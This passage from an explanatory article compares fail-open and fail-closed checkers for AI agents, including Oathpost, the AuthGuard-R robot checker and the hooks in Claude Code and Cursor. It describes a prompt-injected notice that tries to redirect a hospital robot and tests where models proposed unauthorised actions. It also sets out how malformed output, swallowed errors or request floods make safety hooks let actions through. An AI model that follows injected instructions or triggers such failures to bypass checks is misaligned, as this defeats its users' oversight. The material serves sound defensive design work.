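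Observing roles that fail open have the same delay, because Oathpost saves the record before answering them too. The drawback specific to "closed" is the refused calls.

Failing open did not increase the number of completed calls in the runs where the database was down for 20 seconds out of 60. The open role completed 1,888 calls and the closed role 1,984, compared with 3,000 each when nothing failed. Only 62 of the open role's calls ran without a decision. The agents probably spent most of each outage waiting for requests to time out. A shorter timeout would let an open role work faster, but the role would also skip the check whenever the service was merely slow.

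Shaw ran everything on one laptop that was also in ordinary use, and wrote both the service and the tests. The speeds and refusal rates may be quite different elsewhere. The comparison between slow and crashed databases seems more likely to hold generally, because it follows from how the service saves its records.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Refusing an agent's request usually leaves things as they were, which is safe if they were safe before. But a robot may already be in a dangerous position when its checker fails.

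*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a checker for robots whose movements a language model plans. A person signs a *mission* that lists what the robot may do, with which objects and where. Ordinary code compares each proposed action with the mission, and a separate check covers physical safety. In the paper's example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice redirecting packages to Station 103. The model might follow the notice, but the checker would block the new route even if it were safe, because a notice has no authority to change a signed destination.

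AuthGuard-R refuses ordinary actions on any error, including a missing field, outdated information about the robot's surroundings, or a crash in the checking code. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against letting the robot's controller carry out the model's raw command when the checker crashes.

One proposal is to authorise a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Which of these is safe depends on the situation. If a robot arm is pressing on someone's hand, it should let go, but if it is holding a heavy box above someone's head, it should not. The proposal therefore gives the emergency actions their own policy, with narrow conditions for each.

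One of their tests shows why the conditions matter. The mission allowed the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but the policy left out that condition, so the checker wrongly accepted a return to base. Once they added the condition, the checker refused the same action.

An attacker may also want the system to stop. Chepuri and Srivastava count keeping a robot stopped with false warnings as an attack, even though the robot never moves unsafely. A stopped robot does little harm in an empty corridor, but it may do a lot if a patient is waiting for the medicine it is carrying.

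The evidence for the design is preliminary. In 240 attempts to mislead two language models, the models proposed 109 unauthorised actions and AuthGuard-R refused them all. The tests used no physical robot or simulator, and the paper reports no test of the emergency policy.

In software too, it seems right for "closed" to mean the less harmful outcome, which is not always the one where the program blocks an action. Claude Code, for example, can run a hook when the agent is about to finish, and if that hook blocks, the agent has to keep working. A broken hook that blocked by default could keep the agent running when it should have stopped. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the setting that makes failed hooks block has no effect on hooks of this kind.

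### What happens when a hook crashes

Claude Code and Cursor have much the same rules for hooks that check an action before it runs. A script reports its result partly through an *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it ends.

| What the script does | Default | With the strict setting on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns exit code 2 | Blocks the action | Blocks the action |
| Crashes or can't start | Doesn't block | Blocks the action |
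| Takes too long | Doesn't block | Blocks the action |
| Returns malformed JSON with a success code | Doesn't block | Blocks the action |

It is easy to let an action through by mistake, because programs conventionally report failure with exit code 1, and neither product treats 1 as a refusal. A mistyped file name also lets the action through, because the script never starts. In Claude Code the action still has to pass the user's permission rules and any approval prompt, so a failed hook removes only one layer of protection.

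Users can make individual hooks fail closed by setting onFailure to "block" in Claude Code or enabling failClosed in Cursor. Cursor's *Hooks* recommends failClosed for security-critical hooks. Claude Code's setting is available for hooks that run scripts or make web requests, but not for those that call an MCP tool or query a model. For a firm ban, Anthropic recommends permission rules instead of a hook.

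Claude Code's default also depends on the computer's software. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a program that runs Linux-style scripts, some failed hooks block the action. If the user later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same hooks can start to fail open without being edited.

Even setting onFailure to "block" doesn't catch every failure. Claude Code treats plain text from a hook script as a success with no decision. If the user's shell prints a greeting before the hook's JSON, Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text and ignores any refusal in the JSON.

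A script can also fail open by itself. In August 2026, a Cursor user reported in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* that the agent could read files that a hook was supposed to protect, even though failClosed was on. The user concluded that Cursor never ran the hook. A staff member explained that it did run, but Cursor's command-line version on Windows had put an invisible character at the start of the data. The script couldn't parse the data, and its own error handler returned "allow". This was a valid reply, so it didn't trigger failClosed. Similarly, Gemini CLI's safety checker caught errors itself, so they never reached the guards.

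Failing closed can block an agent's work when the check itself fails to run. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, jsolly (2026) described a fault in Cursor that stopped hooks from starting. Because failClosed was on, Cursor blocked the agent's shell commands, though the agent could still edit files. Reloading the window fixed the problem, and sometimes it went away within minutes. jsolly could have turned the hooks off but kept them "for safety reasons".

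Cursor's staff agreed that an internal fault shouldn't count as a refusal by the hook. They fixed the cause and advised keeping failClosed on, but Cursor still handles such faults the same way. Blocking seems right here, since Cursor couldn't know what the hook would have decided. Retrying automatically, as jsolly suggested, would have saved most of the lost work without letting an unchecked command through.

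### When is failing open defensible?

Failing open is easier to justify when the action is reversible. The introductory example in Cursor's documentation is a hook that formats a file after each edit. If the hook crashes, the file stays unformatted until someone runs it again, so stopping the agent makes little sense. Failing open is harder to defend for the tool that scans prompts if part of its job is to catch passwords, because a leak is permanent. That was PolicyGuard's reason for blocking.

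Failing open should also be limited to checks that withhold little authority. The clearest case is an observing role in Oathpost, whose calls run even when the policy would deny them. Failing open there adds no authority and loses only part of the record. On an enforcing role, the same setting permits every call the policy would have refused.

A program can fail open for some actions and closed for others. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that sets the failure behaviour separately for each class of tool. During an outage, an agent could then keep reading documents but not make payments.

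Somebody also has to notice the failure. Oathpost's client supports this fairly well, because it saves a note about each unchecked call before the call runs, so a person can review it later. The notes aren't perfect. When the store of recent counts crashed, 65 calls had both a note and a recorded decision, because the service answered after the client had given up. Claude Code shows a message when a hook fails, which helps only if someone is at the keyboard to see it. A log that nobody reads doesn't meet this condition, as the systemd case showed.

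Finally, an outsider should not be able to cause the failure. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a Cursor user described a hook that refused certain commands and quoted the refused command in its reply. Quotation marks in the command made the reply invalid, and Cursor then ran the command without warning. The user's example came from ordinary programming work, but a stranger who influenced the agent's commands through prompt injection might also cause the check to fail. A Cursor staff member agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks.

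Oathpost may have a similar problem. Each of its worker processes accepts 64 requests at a time and refuses the rest immediately, which looks like an outage to the client. Under "open_with_alert", an agent might be able to bypass the policy by sending enough requests to cause these refusals. Shaw studied accidental faults and didn't test this.

This last condition matters less when the other three clearly hold. For example, an outsider could probably crash the hook that tidies files by getting an unusual enough file into the project, but the only result would be some untidy code.
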